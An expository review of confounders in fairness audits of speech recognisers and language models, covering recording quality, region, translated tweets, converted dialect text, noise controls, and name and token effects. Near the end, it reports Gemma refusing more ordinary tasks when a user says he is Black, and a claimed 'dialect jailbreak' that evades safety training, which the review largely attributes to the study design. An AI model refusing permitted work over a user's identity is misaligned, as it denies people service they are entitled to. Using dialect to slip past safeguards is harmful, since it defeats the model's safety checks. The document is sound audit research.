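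Their other argument was that Sacramento, a city, and Humboldt County, a rural area, had similar error rates despite regional differences in speech within California. This makes a large gap between urban and rural error rates unlikely, at least in California, but it has little bearing on how California differs from the East Coast.

The Rochester result is more informative. The speakers there were Black, lived in the East and belonged to the same corpus as the others, yet their median WER was only 2 points above Sacramento's. Being from the East or in CORAAL was therefore not enough to produce a high error rate, and, as Herron and colleagues point out, neither was being Black. But the Rochester sample had only 13 people, and Koenecke and colleagues could not tell whether they were typical of Black speakers in the city.

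Washington supplied more than half of the Black speakers. Its interviewers used digital equipment in 2016, so old cassettes cannot explain its median word error rate of 31%.

### Cassette tapes in Princeville

Koenecke and colleagues knew about the cassettes and thought them unlikely to affect the main results. In *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) tested whether the cassettes did affect them. They call the problem confounding by provenance. Recording quality affects the error rate and varies between sites where people speak differently, so an auditor who compares the sites can attribute errors caused by poor recordings to dialect.

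They ran Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on a newer release of CORAAL with seven sets of interviews. These are the error rates for whole interviews, including the interviewer's speech:

| Interviews | Recording | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Princeville | Tape | 33% |
| Lower East Side, New York City | Digital, but no separate microphone for the interviewee | 27% |
| Washington, older set | Tape | 22% |
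| Atlanta, Georgia | Digital | 21% |
| Washington, newer set | Digital | 20% |
| Valdosta, Georgia | Digital | 19% |
| Rochester | Digital | 14% |

The three sets with the poorest recording arrangements have the three highest error rates. But the error rates for the two Washington sets differ by only about 2 points, although the older set dates from the late 1960s. When Li and colleagues gave Whisper single utterances instead of whole interviews, it did considerably worse on all three poorly recorded sets than on the others. Poor audio may reduce accuracy more when the system has little context.

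The difference was greatest in Princeville, where the WER for single utterances was 56%, compared with 25% to 27% for the two sites in Georgia. Li and colleagues then found a documentary film that used professional equipment to record Princeville residents answering similar questions. Whisper's WER on 316 utterances by Black residents in the film was 29%, close to the Georgia figures.

That 27-point difference is larger than the racial gap in the 2020 audit, but it cannot be subtracted from that gap. Tapes affected only 21 of the 73 Black speakers in the audit, and Koenecke and colleagues had already excluded recordings with obvious background noise. Film editors also tend to choose clear, fluent passages, and people may speak more carefully to a film crew. Li and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and say future studies should examine speaking style.

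The language in Princeville is distinctive too. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on the transcripts from each site and measured how well it predicted the text from the others. Perplexity, the measure they used, is roughly the number of characters the model has to choose between at each step. Princeville's transcripts had the highest average perplexity, at 10.7, followed by those from Valdosta, which is also rural, at 9.1. Recording on cassette doesn't change the words in a careful human transcript, so Princeville has both unusual language and poor recordings.

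Li and colleagues also trained Whisper further on CORAAL. The average WER fell from 34% to 27% on unseen utterances from the corpus, but rose from 29% to 82% on the documentary. The model may have adapted to peculiarities of the corpus rather than to African American English in general. If so, confounding by provenance can mislead developers as well as auditors, because an apparent reduction in bias may disappear when the recordings change.

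This study had no white speakers. It shows that recording can make a large difference within a corpus of Black speakers, but not how large the racial gap would be if everyone had the same equipment.

### Black and white speakers from the same region

Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, removed the two main confounders by design. All their speakers were long-term residents of the Pacific Northwest, and one project had recorded them under consistent conditions. Scott and colleagues chose four people from each of four ethnic groups, two men and two women. The speakers read words from a list inside a fixed sentence ("write ___ today"), so the wording was the same as well. The systems date from 2022:

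| Speakers | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| White | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| Chicano | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Yakama (Native American) | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% | 21% |

The gap between African American and white speakers averaged 5 points. It was 10 points for Apple and Google and 2 for Amazon, while IBM's system was equally inaccurate for both groups. By contrast, all five systems had a large gap in the 2020 audit.

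Scott and colleagues report highly significant differences between ethnic groups, but four people cannot represent a group well. If one of the four had a WER 20 points higher than the other three, the group's average would rise by 5 points, which is the entire gap. Herron and colleagues calculate that a typical audit needs about 35 speakers per group to detect even a 10-point gap. Word lists may also understate the problem, since people use fewer dialect features when they read isolated words than in conversation.

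Scott and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to vowels, such as whether a speaker pronounces "pin" and "pen" alike, but their evidence for this is thin. Of the 1,854 errors Apple's system made on the African American speakers, only 13 coincided with any of the three pronunciation features for which the study gives counts. The study is better evidence that a gap can exist within one region than of what causes it.

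A study of patients in New York City holds the setting constant in another way. Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, recorded conversations between patients and nurses from one home healthcare provider. Both people wore the same model of wireless microphone. The researchers recorded 35 Black and white patients but transcribed only the ten longest suitable conversations, five from each group. The median WERs were:

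| System | Black patients | White patients | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, general version | 50% | 33% | 0.016 |
| Amazon, medical version | 54% | 37% | 0.0012 |
| Whisper | 75% | 72% | 0.66 |

Amazon's 17-point gap in natural conversation is close to the gap in the 2020 audit, and neither tape nor a different research project can explain it. Utterance length probably doesn't explain it either. The general Amazon system did much worse on very short utterances, but utterances averaged about 13 words in both groups. Whisper made so many errors for everyone that there was little room for a difference, so its small gap is less encouraging than it looks.

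The P values were calculated as if the 860 utterances were independent, although they came from only ten people. The mixed-effects regression for speech audits corrects this mistake. Some of the patients had lung disease, and one had a disease of the blood vessels in the brain. Either condition can affect speech, and one such patient could shift the results in a group of five. Patients of the same provider also did not necessarily grow up in the same region, and Zolnoori and colleagues mention that New Yorkers moved to the city at very different ages.

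### A larger test with newer systems

Meta's Fair-Speech dataset has far more speakers. It contains voice-assistant commands recorded by 593 paid volunteers in the United States. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) used it to test nine speech recognisers, including several that use a large language model to turn sound into text. They wanted to know whether such models, whose training text is mostly standard English, make the racial gap worse.

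Black speakers had the highest word error rate (WER) of any ethnic group in all nine systems, and the difference from white speakers was statistically significant in eight. The most accurate system, Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had a WER of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. This 5.7-point gap is much smaller than the 16-point gap in 2020, but the ratio between the two groups' error rates, about 3 to 1, is larger.

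The exception was a newer version of Whisper, large-v3, with error rates of 10.3% for Black speakers and 9.4% for white speakers. Ginjala and colleagues treat this as a real improvement in racial fairness. However, Whisper was less accurate than Qwen3 for both groups, so a Black user would still get fewer errors from Qwen3, despite its larger gap. Whisper's gap is small because it was much less accurate than Qwen3 for white speakers.

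Sources disagree about how well Fair-Speech controls the wording. Ginjala and colleagues write that everyone read the same sentences, which would make the whole dataset an identical-phrase test. Herron and colleagues write that people spoke commands rather than reading them. Either way, the wording of short commands varies less between speakers than that of life-story interviews, and all the recordings come from one project.

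Herron and colleagues analysed the same dataset with three older systems and found clear signs of stratification. Men appeared to have about twice the word error rate of women, people aged 31 to 45 did worse than every other age group, and native English speakers did slightly worse than average. None of these results is very plausible. The men in Fair-Speech were far more likely than the women to be African American, so the comparison between men and women was partly a comparison between ethnic groups.

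Herron and colleagues removed noisy recordings and extreme outliers, then compared only people who were alike on all the other recorded traits. The average differences by gender and age were no longer significant, and the poor result for native English speakers came from the Black speakers among them. But speech recognition still worked worse than average for Black speakers and better than average for white speakers, whatever their gender, age, first language and social class.

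This is good evidence that the racial gap in Fair-Speech does not come from those other traits. It does not show how much of the gap comes from region, because neither Herron and colleagues nor Ginjala and colleagues compared Black and white speakers from the same part of the country. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* lists geographic variation among the features the dataset's labels cover.

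There is also little reason to assume that gaps between accents will disappear as systems improve. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average word error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 points, between southern British and Irish speakers, to 26 points, between American speakers and Vietnamese speakers of English. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those, which compared British and Irish accents, it had begun to grow again with the latest releases.

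These results do not directly change estimates of the racial gap, because the datasets cover British, Irish and non-native accents rather than African American English. At least one dataset also mixes recording sources. The spontaneous speech dataset had no native speaker, so one of the researchers recorded a single sample to represent American English. Any difference between that recording and the others becomes part of the estimated accent gap.

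### Which features of African American English cause errors?

If dialect causes part of the gap, speech recognizers should make more errors on the same person's speech when that person uses more features of the dialect. Comparing utterances from the same speaker removes most differences in region and recording, much as comparing siblings removes differences in ancestry.

Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, came close to this design. They tested five systems on 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers in CORAAL and used a regression that gave each speaker a separate baseline. They looked at two features, consonant cluster reduction (as when "test" sounds like "tes") and the null copula (leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy").

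The null copula raised an utterance's WER by 9.7 to 13.6 points, depending on the system. Consonant cluster reduction made systems more likely to get the affected word wrong, but raised the utterance's WER by about 3 points at most. For four of the five systems, that increase disappeared when Mojarad and Tang counted each utterance only once. When the two features occurred together, their effects added up, with no sign that either made the other worse. Larger or better-trained versions of a system made fewer errors overall, but the effects of the two features did not consistently shrink.

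The effect of the null copula may partly reflect how WER is calculated. If someone says "they walking too fast" and the system writes "they are walking too fast", the added word counts as an error even though the meaning is the same. In an eight-word utterance, one such error raises the WER by 12.5 percentage points.

The estimates are also less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. A computer program identified the reduced consonants, and its labels matched one human annotator's on 64% of words and another's on only 41%. The two annotators agreed with each other on 60%. Such unreliable labels would normally make an effect look smaller than it is. Among the utterances that could contain both features, most of those with "is" or "are" came from the newer, digital Washington interviews, while those without came from a wider range of sites. Using a separate baseline for each speaker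 reduces the effect of this difference but cannot remove it for people who contributed only one kind of utterance.

The null copula is also too rare to explain much of the gap between Black and white speakers. In the 150 snippets that the linguist coded for the 2020 audit, the average snippet had 47 words, with 0.5 grammatical features and 3.5 pronunciation features of African American English. If each grammatical feature caused one extra error, the WER would rise by only about 1 percentage point. This fits the identical-phrase test, in which the gap remained even though the speakers said the same words. Pronunciation is a more likely cause, although consonant cluster reduction alone does not seem to explain the gap.

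### How much of the gap survives?

The relative gap in the 2020 audit did not shrink when the wording was held constant. Better recordings than Princeville's cassettes would probably have lowered the error rate there, perhaps by a lot. But Washington's error rate was also far above California's, and none of its recordings were on cassette, so cassettes may have widened the gap but did not create it.

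Region is harder to rule out. Within the Pacific Northwest, the average WER for African American speakers was about a third higher than for white speakers, compared with nearly double in the earlier study. But the later study also used different systems and replaced conversation with word lists, so the smaller gap does not show that region explains the difference. In New York, where the speech was conversational, Amazon's median WER was about 50% higher for Black patients. Adjusting for dialect might shrink these gaps further, but dialect may be part of the difference that an audit should measure.

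With every control researchers have tried, a racial gap has remained in some systems but not all. No one knows how large the gap would be without differences in region and recording. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues called for tests of Black and white speakers from the same region. The studies in the Pacific Northwest and New York come closest to such a test, but the speech they transcribed came from only nine Black speakers in total.

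## Do dialect audits of language models measure dialect alone?

Audits of written dialect avoid differences in microphones and recording rooms, but the texts they compare can still differ in more than dialect. Auditors usually give a language model two sets of texts, one in African American English and one in Standard American English, the variety that schools and employers generally expect. Depending on how the texts were found or produced, the two sets may also differ in topic, tone or meaning.

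### Matched guise probing

Sociolinguists have long used the matched guise technique, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' character. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted it to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* and called their version matched guise probing.

They start with a pair of texts. One tweet in African American English begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and ends "cus they be feelin too real". The standard version begins "I am so happy" and ends "because they feel too real". They put each version into a sentence such as "a person who says ___ tends to be" and record how probable the model considers a particular next word, such as "lazy". The prompt never mentions race. The score for a word $x$ is

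$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{P(x \mid a_i)}{P(x \mid s_i)}$$

where $a_i$ and $s_i$ are the African American and standard versions of text $i$, inserted into the prompt, and $n$ is the number of pairs. If "lazy" has a probability of 2.2% after the first version and 2.0% after the second, that pair contributes about 0.095. A positive score means that the model associates the word more with African American English.

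Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the prompt described someone as Black, GPT-4's strongest associations were words like "passionate" and "intelligent". When the prompt contained only text in African American English, its strongest associations were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The models also associated the dialect with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard rather than professor or economist. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In murder cases, they chose a death sentence over a life sentence 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

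These percentages combine two sets of texts. The first contains 2,019 tweets in African American English with standard translations. For the second, the researchers sampled 2,000 tweets, half in language strongly associated with African Americans and half in language strongly associated with white people. These tweets were not translations of each other, so they could differ in topic. Hofmann and colleagues included them because a real employer screening social media posts would not see matched pairs. The study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, gives separate results for the two sets:

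| Decision | Translated pairs (African American v standard) | Unrelated tweets (African American v standard) |
|---|---|---|
| Convict | 67.6% v 59.1% | 70.9% v 68.2% |
| Sentence to death | 27.3% v 24.3% | 28.4% v 19.9% |
| Judge to have a low IQ | 65.2% v 60.5% | 70.7% v 59.9% |

All six gaps are in the same direction, but their sizes vary widely. The gap in convictions is 8.5 percentage points with translated pairs and 2.7 with unrelated tweets, while the gap in death sentences is 3.0 points with translated pairs and 8.5 with unrelated tweets. If dialect were the only difference that mattered, the two sets should have given more similar results. The correlation between GPT-3.5's adjective rankings in the two sets was also only 0.19, compared with 0.70 or higher for the three older models. There was too little GPT-4 data for this comparison.

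### Swearing and formality in the paired tweets

Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, argue that auditors should not use the translated pairs for this kind of test. Crowdworkers wrote the standard versions for an earlier project, with instructions to correct punctuation, spell out acronyms and remove emoticons. These changes make a text more formal without changing its dialect. The crowdworkers were also supposed to keep swear words, apart from the n-word, but they often removed them. Harvey and colleagues searched for ten common swear words and found that in over 10% of pairs, the original contained more of them than the translation. Language models tend to respond more negatively to toxic text, so swearing alone could produce some of the gap.

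Translation can also change the meaning. In one example that Hofmann and colleagues print, a crowdworker translated "finna go to sleep", which means "about to go to sleep", as "finally going to sleep".

Swearing seems unlikely to explain the whole 8.5-point gap in convictions. It differed in more than 10% of the pairs, so it could in theory, but only if it changed the verdict in most of them. Formality is harder to dismiss because the instructions could affect almost every pair.

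The unrelated tweets are a partial check on this. They were unedited, and the standard English ones include swearing, "lol" and missing punctuation. Harvey and colleagues suggest that ordinary tweets from the same source would make a fairer comparison. The conviction rate for African American English was similar in both sets, but the rate for standard English was 59.1% with the crowdworkers' translations and 68.2% with real tweets, as one would expect if formal writing made a defendant seem more innocent. The death sentence results don't fit that explanation, since the rate for standard English was lower with real tweets. Topic could explain that result, but nobody has separated the effects of topic and formality.

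Hofmann and colleagues' best answer to the criticism is a test of single dialect features. They compared short phrases such as "she be drinking" and "she's usually drinking", which differ in one grammatical feature and contain no swearing, emoticons or change of topic. They measured how much more the dialect version raised the scores of adjectives from a 1933 list of stereotypes about African Americans than the scores of other adjectives. A value of 0.1 means the stereotypical adjectives became about 10% more probable relative to the others.

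The average was above zero for all eight features, ranging from 0.013 for leaving the "-s" off verbs ("she sing") to 0.111 for the habitual "be". The translated tweets gave 0.097 in the same models, so a single word of dialect can have as large an effect as a whole tweet. This is good evidence that the models reacted to dialect itself. However, the researchers ran this test only on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, and only for adjectives, so we cannot use it to determine how much of GPT-4's 14.5-point gap in convictions came from dialect.

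### Translating into standard English and back

A larger audit from July 2026, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, was designed to measure what translation adds. The researchers started with 17,495 real tweets in African American English and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to translate each one into standard English and then back. After dropping 16 tweets whose translation failed, they asked six models, all released in 2024 or 2025, whether each version was positive, negative or neutral.

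If a model gives the original and the back-translation the same label, the translation probably preserved whatever the label depends on. The researchers therefore separately analyzed the tweets that met this condition and whose back-translations native speakers had judged natural. The standard version still received a different label in 13% to 48% of these tweets, depending on the model, compared with 15% to 53% of all tweets. Changes introduced by translation therefore seem to explain only a small part of the disagreement.

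We can probably learn little about dialect from the figures for the two worst models. Llama 3.1 70B labelled the original and standard versions differently for 53% of tweets. But we can estimate from the published rates that it also labelled the two African American English versions differently for nearly half of them, so almost any rewording could change its answer. A smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 shows the same pattern. There is much better evidence of an effect of dialect in the other four models, which labelled the original and standard versions differently for 15% to 22% of tweets, but the two African American English versions differently for only about 3% to 8%.

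Back-translation does not fully answer the criticism about formality. A translator could make a tweet more formal when putting it into standard English, then make it casual again when translating it back. The original and the back-translation would receive the same label, but the standard version would still differ from both in tone.

### Dialect and typing errors in an audit of Amazon Rufus

Harvey and colleagues audited Rufus, the shopping chatbot in Amazon's US app, without using translators. They began with example questions that Amazon had published, such as whether a jacket was machine washable. A program called Multi-VALUE then rewrote the questions by rule into African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. It relies on a database in which linguists have recorded how common each of 235 features is in different varieties of English.

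The researchers varied formality independently of dialect. They used each question as it was, then put it in lower case, then removed the punctuation, and finally added typing errors. Six varieties of English and four levels of formality gave 24 combinations with 30 prompts each, or 720 prompts in total. This let them compare dialects at the same level of formality, which the paired tweets do not allow.

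Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to prompts in standard English. Typos made this worse, but among prompts with typos, only those in Singaporean English got significantly more wrong answers than the standard ones.

Much of the problem came from one feature, the null copula (leaving out a form of "to be", such as "is"), which is common in African American and Singaporean English. When a question about a specific product contained "is", Rufus gave a wrong response to 6 of 108 prompts (6%). When the question left it out, as in "This jacket machine washable?", Rufus got 25 of 36 wrong (69%), typically by searching for other products. The difference is too large for chance in sampling prompts to explain, but the 144 prompts seem to come from only six questions, since each question had 24 versions. The percentages might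 be quite different for other questions.

It is also unclear whether Rufus was responding to the dialect itself. A question without "is" resembles the keywords people type into a search box, which may be why Rufus ran a search. If so, it would fail in the same way for a standard English speaker who dropped "is" while typing quickly. But the audit measured whether customers got a useful answer, and people whose dialect leaves out "is" would run into this failure more often, whatever its cause.

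### The limits of converted text

Multi-VALUE changes some dialects more than others. It applies a feature every time if linguists rate it as obligatory, 60% of the time if it is moderately common and 30% of the time if it is rare. The database lists 76 features for Appalachian English, 19 of them pervasive, but only 32 for Chicano English, one of them pervasive. Many of the Chicano English prompts were identical to the standard ones. Some Appalachian prompts had so many changes that the researchers judged the meaning to be different, so they discarded those prompts and generated new ones.

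Comparing dialects therefore partly means comparing numbers of changes. Rufus did not do significantly worse on Chicano English, but many of the prompts contained no Chicano English, so this is little evidence that it handles the dialect well. It also did not do significantly worse on Appalachian English, despite that dialect's long list of features, so the kind of change seems to matter as well as the number.

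The same problem affects one of Hofmann and colleagues' checks. To test whether models are prejudiced against dialects in general, they compared versions of the same stories in three dialects. The stereotype measure was 0.029 for African American English, 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English. They concluded that the prejudice against African American English goes beyond a general prejudice against dialects. But in another test, sentences with at least three features of African American English scored 0.069, while those with one scored 0.029. If the African American English versions of the stories contained more dialect features than the others, that could explain some of the difference between dialects.

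Converted text can also be unlike anything a speaker would write. Multi-VALUE changes grammar and some features of pronunciation but leaves vocabulary mostly unchanged. Harvey and colleagues say that an audit based on it can show bias against text in African American English but can't establish bias against Black Americans. They would prefer prompts written by speakers of each dialect, which cost more to collect.

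They warn against using a language model for the conversion because such models exaggerate dialect features. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, compared text from three models with interviews and tweets by native speakers and found that the models' text also reproduced stereotypes about African Americans. An auditor who used such text as a prompt would be testing the response to those stereotypes as well as to dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites earlier work that found artificial text could also make the problem look smaller than it is.

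### Noisy text as a control

A model might respond negatively to any text that departs from standard English, including text full of mistakes. To test this, Hofmann and colleagues added random errors to the standard English versions of the tweets, altering each word with a probability of 25% by inserting, deleting or replacing letters or whole words. If irregularity alone caused the stereotypes, the altered text should have produced the same ones as the dialect.

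Adding noise to the cleaned-up translations of the tweets produced about half the effect of the dialect, 0.048 compared with 0.097. The models found the noisy text much harder to predict than the original tweets in African American English, so the smaller effect was not due to the noise being too mild. The researchers also tested an invented error that does not occur in the dialect, "he am going", and it had no detectable effect (−0.005). A general bias against errors is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, at least in GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. These results do not address the criticism about swearing, because the researchers compared the original tweets with noisy versions of the cleaned-up translations.

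In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) used a similar control with ten newer models, including GPT-5 Mini. They paired 350 Wikipedia texts in seven regional varieties, such as Bavarian and Low German, with standard German translations that GPT-4o produced and a native speaker corrected. Encyclopedia articles are unlikely to contain much swearing or slang in either version, so this design largely avoids the main problem with the tweets.

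Each prompt showed the model both versions, one by "Writer A" and one by "Writer B", and asked which writer each of ten adjectives described. For a trait such as "uneducated", five of the adjectives fitted it and five meant the opposite. The bias score is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\text{stereotypical adjectives given to the dialect writer}}{\text{all adjectives given to the dialect writer}} + \frac{\text{opposite adjectives given to the standard writer}}{\text{all adjectives given to the standard writer}} - 1$$

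A score of 0 means no consistent association, and a score of 1 means the model always followed the stereotype. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for "uneducated". In a separate test, it had to recommend one writer for each of two jobs, such as farmworker and psychiatrist, and it scored 0.91 on the same scale.

These scores measure how consistently a model prefers one writer over another, not how strongly. The model saw both writers at once and had to choose between them, so a slight but consistent preference could give the same score as a strong one. Hofmann and colleagues showed each text separately, so their results are not comparable with these.

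For the noise control, Bui and colleagues replaced the dialect text with standard German in which each word had a 50% chance of being altered. Bias was stronger against the dialect than against the noisy text in all ten models and for every trait except friendliness. The difference was statistically significant in every model for "careless" and "rural", and in most models for the other traits. Scores also varied little between topics and were around 0.50 for both biographies and geography articles.

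It is hard to know how much noise makes a fair comparison. Altering half the words in a text may disrupt it less than writing it in Low German does. If so, a stronger reaction to the dialect could still be a reaction to irregularity. A better control would adjust the noise until both texts were equally hard for the model to predict.

### Dialect cues and stated identity

Auditors can avoid differences between texts by stating a person's group in the prompt instead of including sample texts. Bui and colleagues did this with descriptions such as "writes in Bavarian dialect", and the bias remained. In job recommendations and other decisions, the two methods differed significantly in 52 of 60 comparisons, and the label produced more bias than the text in 88% of those 52. Errors and topic differences in the sample texts cannot explain bias that appears without them. However, a model can produce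 stereotypes about Bavarian speakers even if it cannot identify written Bavarian, so the label cannot replace a test with real dialect.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared stated identity and dialect as cues to a user's background, using African American English and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. They gave Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about politics, religion, race and gender, and asked for a one-sentence response. In one condition, the user said he was a Black, Singaporean or white man who worked as a sales executive. In the other, the prompt had no biography, and the instruction was in African American English, Singlish or standard English. The unfinished sentence was always in standard English.

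They measured how often the model failed to complete the task, how closely its response resembled the original Wikipedia text, and how negative it was compared with that text. The table shows the average differences from a user who said he was white (for stated identity) or from the standard English instruction (for dialect cues):

| Outcome | Said he was Black | African American English | Said he was Singaporean | Singlish |
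|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals (Gemma only) | +7.5 points | +0.6 points | −1.8 points | −3.5 points |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | −0.008 | −0.003 | −0.010 | +0.007 |
| Negativity | −0.005 | +0.006 | −0.008 | +0.016 |

The biographies differed by only one word, so the 7.5-point increase in Gemma's refusals is strong evidence that the word "Black" caused it. The differences in similarity and negativity are very small on scales that run roughly from 0 to 1. Qwen never refused, so the refusal results describe only Gemma. Of the 1,743 responses counted as refusals, only 38 cited a policy or declined outright. The rest did things like asking for the full prompt, so most refusals were not safety decisions.

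Haq and Saldías describe a "dialect jailbreak", in which writing in dialect gets past a model's safety training and brings refusals close to zero. Their control condition suggests that most of the drop came from leaving out the user's biography. Out of about 2,200 prompts per condition, Gemma gave 630 indirect refusals when the user said he was Black, 116 when the instruction was in African American English with no biography, and 95 when it was in standard English with no biography. Singlish, with 16, was the only dialect that reduced refusals compared with standard English.

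Even that result depends on the wording of one sentence. The researchers wrote a single instruction for each dialect and reused it with every prompt, so the 2,219 prompts contain only one sample of each dialect. They checked the dialect features against linguistic descriptions but did not use instructions written by native speakers. The African American English version opens with "Yo" and, as printed, contains the garbled phrase "hit with a me a quick lil'", so it differs from the standard version in friendliness and clarity as well as dialect. Testing several instructions per dialect, written by people who speak it, would show whether Gemma was responding to Singlish or just to the one Singlish instruction.

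## What else changes when an audit changes a name, a language or a country?

Auditors who use paired prompts often signal a person's race or gender by changing only the name, for instance from Emily to Lakisha on the same résumé. But a name can also suggest class, age or country of birth, and a model's tokenizer may keep one name whole and split another into several tokens. Translating a prompt or setting it in another country introduces even more differences.

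### What a name signals besides race

Two names can be equally associated with Black Americans and still suggest different social classes. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) compared names using New York birth records. About 92% of the children named DaQuan and 92% of those named Jabari had Black mothers. But only 13% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 57% of those who chose Jabari.

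Gaddis then asked 7,881 Americans which race they associated with various names. They recognized Black names as Black 92% of the time when the names came from the quarter with the least educated mothers, but only 60% of the time when they came from the quarter with the most educated mothers. The pattern for white names was weaker and ran the other way, from 64% in the least educated quarter to 76% in the most educated. An auditor who picks the most recognizable names will therefore tend to choose Black names from less educated families and white names from more educated ones. Matching the names on mothers' education would reduce this difference, but fewer people would recognize the Black names as Black.

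In five surveys, *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* found that Americans tend to think people with typically Black or Hispanic names have less education, lower incomes and a lower social class.

Language models make similar inferences. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) asked models what they inferred from the names alone in *AgentFairBench*, a test of hiring, lending and medical triage decisions. Two models judged people with the Hispanic names to be foreign-born in 70% and 100% of their ratings, compared with at most 10% for the Black and white names. Morla and colleagues therefore do not interpret their results for Hispanic names as effects of race.

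Age and popularity can matter too. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, gave small open models pairs of first names and asked which fitted better in a sentence, such as one about filling out taxes. They estimated the effects of race, gender, age and popularity together. All five models in this analysis favoured the more popular name. Three favoured the name more common among white people, and two slightly favoured the other name. If the white names in an audit are also more popular, a preference for popular names could look like racial bias.

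### Name frequency and token length

Language models process text in pieces called tokens. A common name is often a single token, while a rarer one takes several. "Emily" may be one token and "Emilee" two ("Emi" and "lee"). Since names common among white Americans are more likely to be single tokens, an audit that compares names by race may also compare them by length in tokens.

In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) separated the effect of a name's token length from the effects of the race and gender associated with it. They used 686 names, with up to 30 for each combination of race, gender and token length. They tested BERT, an early language model, on multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations in which the name should not affect the answer. For each name, they recorded how often the model chose wrong answers containing particular words. When the person was called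 Nichelle, for example, it chose wrong answers containing "violent" 183 times out of 5,457.

This gave every name a profile of hundreds of error rates. An and Rudinger then tested whether a simple rule could use these profiles to sort names into two groups. If the model's errors were similar for both groups, the rule would be right about half the time. It perfectly separated single-token names of Black women from single-token names of white women. It also usually separated names of the same race and gender that differed in token length. Race and token length were therefore each related to the model's behaviour when the other was held constant.

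Results for two other early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, were similar but weaker. Near-perfect separation does not mean the differences were large or that they disadvantaged one group. Names with the same number of tokens can also differ in how often they appear in a model's training text.

The imbalance in token length persists in more recent tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) examined 12 of them in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* Among 7,469 fairly common names, 47% of white names and 18% of Black names were a single token in at least one tokenizer. After adjusting for frequency, spelling length and gender, the odds that a Black name was a single token were still 0.42 times those for a white name.

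Nayeem and Rafiei then matched 200 single-token names with names of two or three tokens from the same race and gender group, with similar frequency and spelling length. They measured which adjectives the models' internal states favoured in settings such as hiring and lending, and found systematic differences between the two sets of names in all eight race and gender groups. They could not match names on how often they appeared in each model's training data, so they do not claim that tokenization itself caused the differences.

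Bhetwal and colleagues, by contrast, saw no clear relationship between token length and which names their models chose. But they drew names from the 500 most popular for each gender and decade, which probably left out many of the names that tokenizers split into several pieces.

Token length can therefore meet both conditions for a false association. Adjusting for it would help explain a gap, but the gap could still affect a real applicant called Nichelle, who cannot choose how a tokenizer splits her name.

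### Why a few names are like a few families

A name can also have its own quirks, such as an unusual spelling or a celebrity who shares it. If an auditor uses only a few names per group, these quirks may not average out, and one group can do better by luck.

Suppose an audit uses $m$ names per group and sends $r$ separate applications under each name. The standard error (SE) of the gap between two groups is then given by

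$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{2\sigma_n^2}{m} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{mr}$$

where $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation between names in the same group and $\sigma_e$ is the remaining variation between applications. Sending more applications per name shrinks only the second term.

Applications under the same name are not independent, just as recordings of one speaker or members of one family are not. If shortlisting rates for names in the same group have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, an audit with five names per group has a standard error of at least 1.9 points in the difference between two groups, even with a million applications. The minimum falls to 0.6 points with 50 names per group and 0.13 with 1,000.

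However, using more names will not remove a difference in class. If the Black names in an audit suggest less education on average than the white names, that difference will distort the result as much with 500 names as with five. In genetic terms, this is a problem of stratification, while having few names is a problem of relatedness.

Pronunciation may have affected the results of Morla and colleagues, who used 30 names across six groups defined by race and gender. White men's names received the lowest scores in all four hiring tests that found a significant group difference, but people had also rated those names the second-hardest to pronounce. When the researchers excluded every name with the surname that was hardest to pronounce, white men's names still scored lowest in three of the four tests. With only 30 names, the researchers could not rule out pronunciation as part of the explanation.

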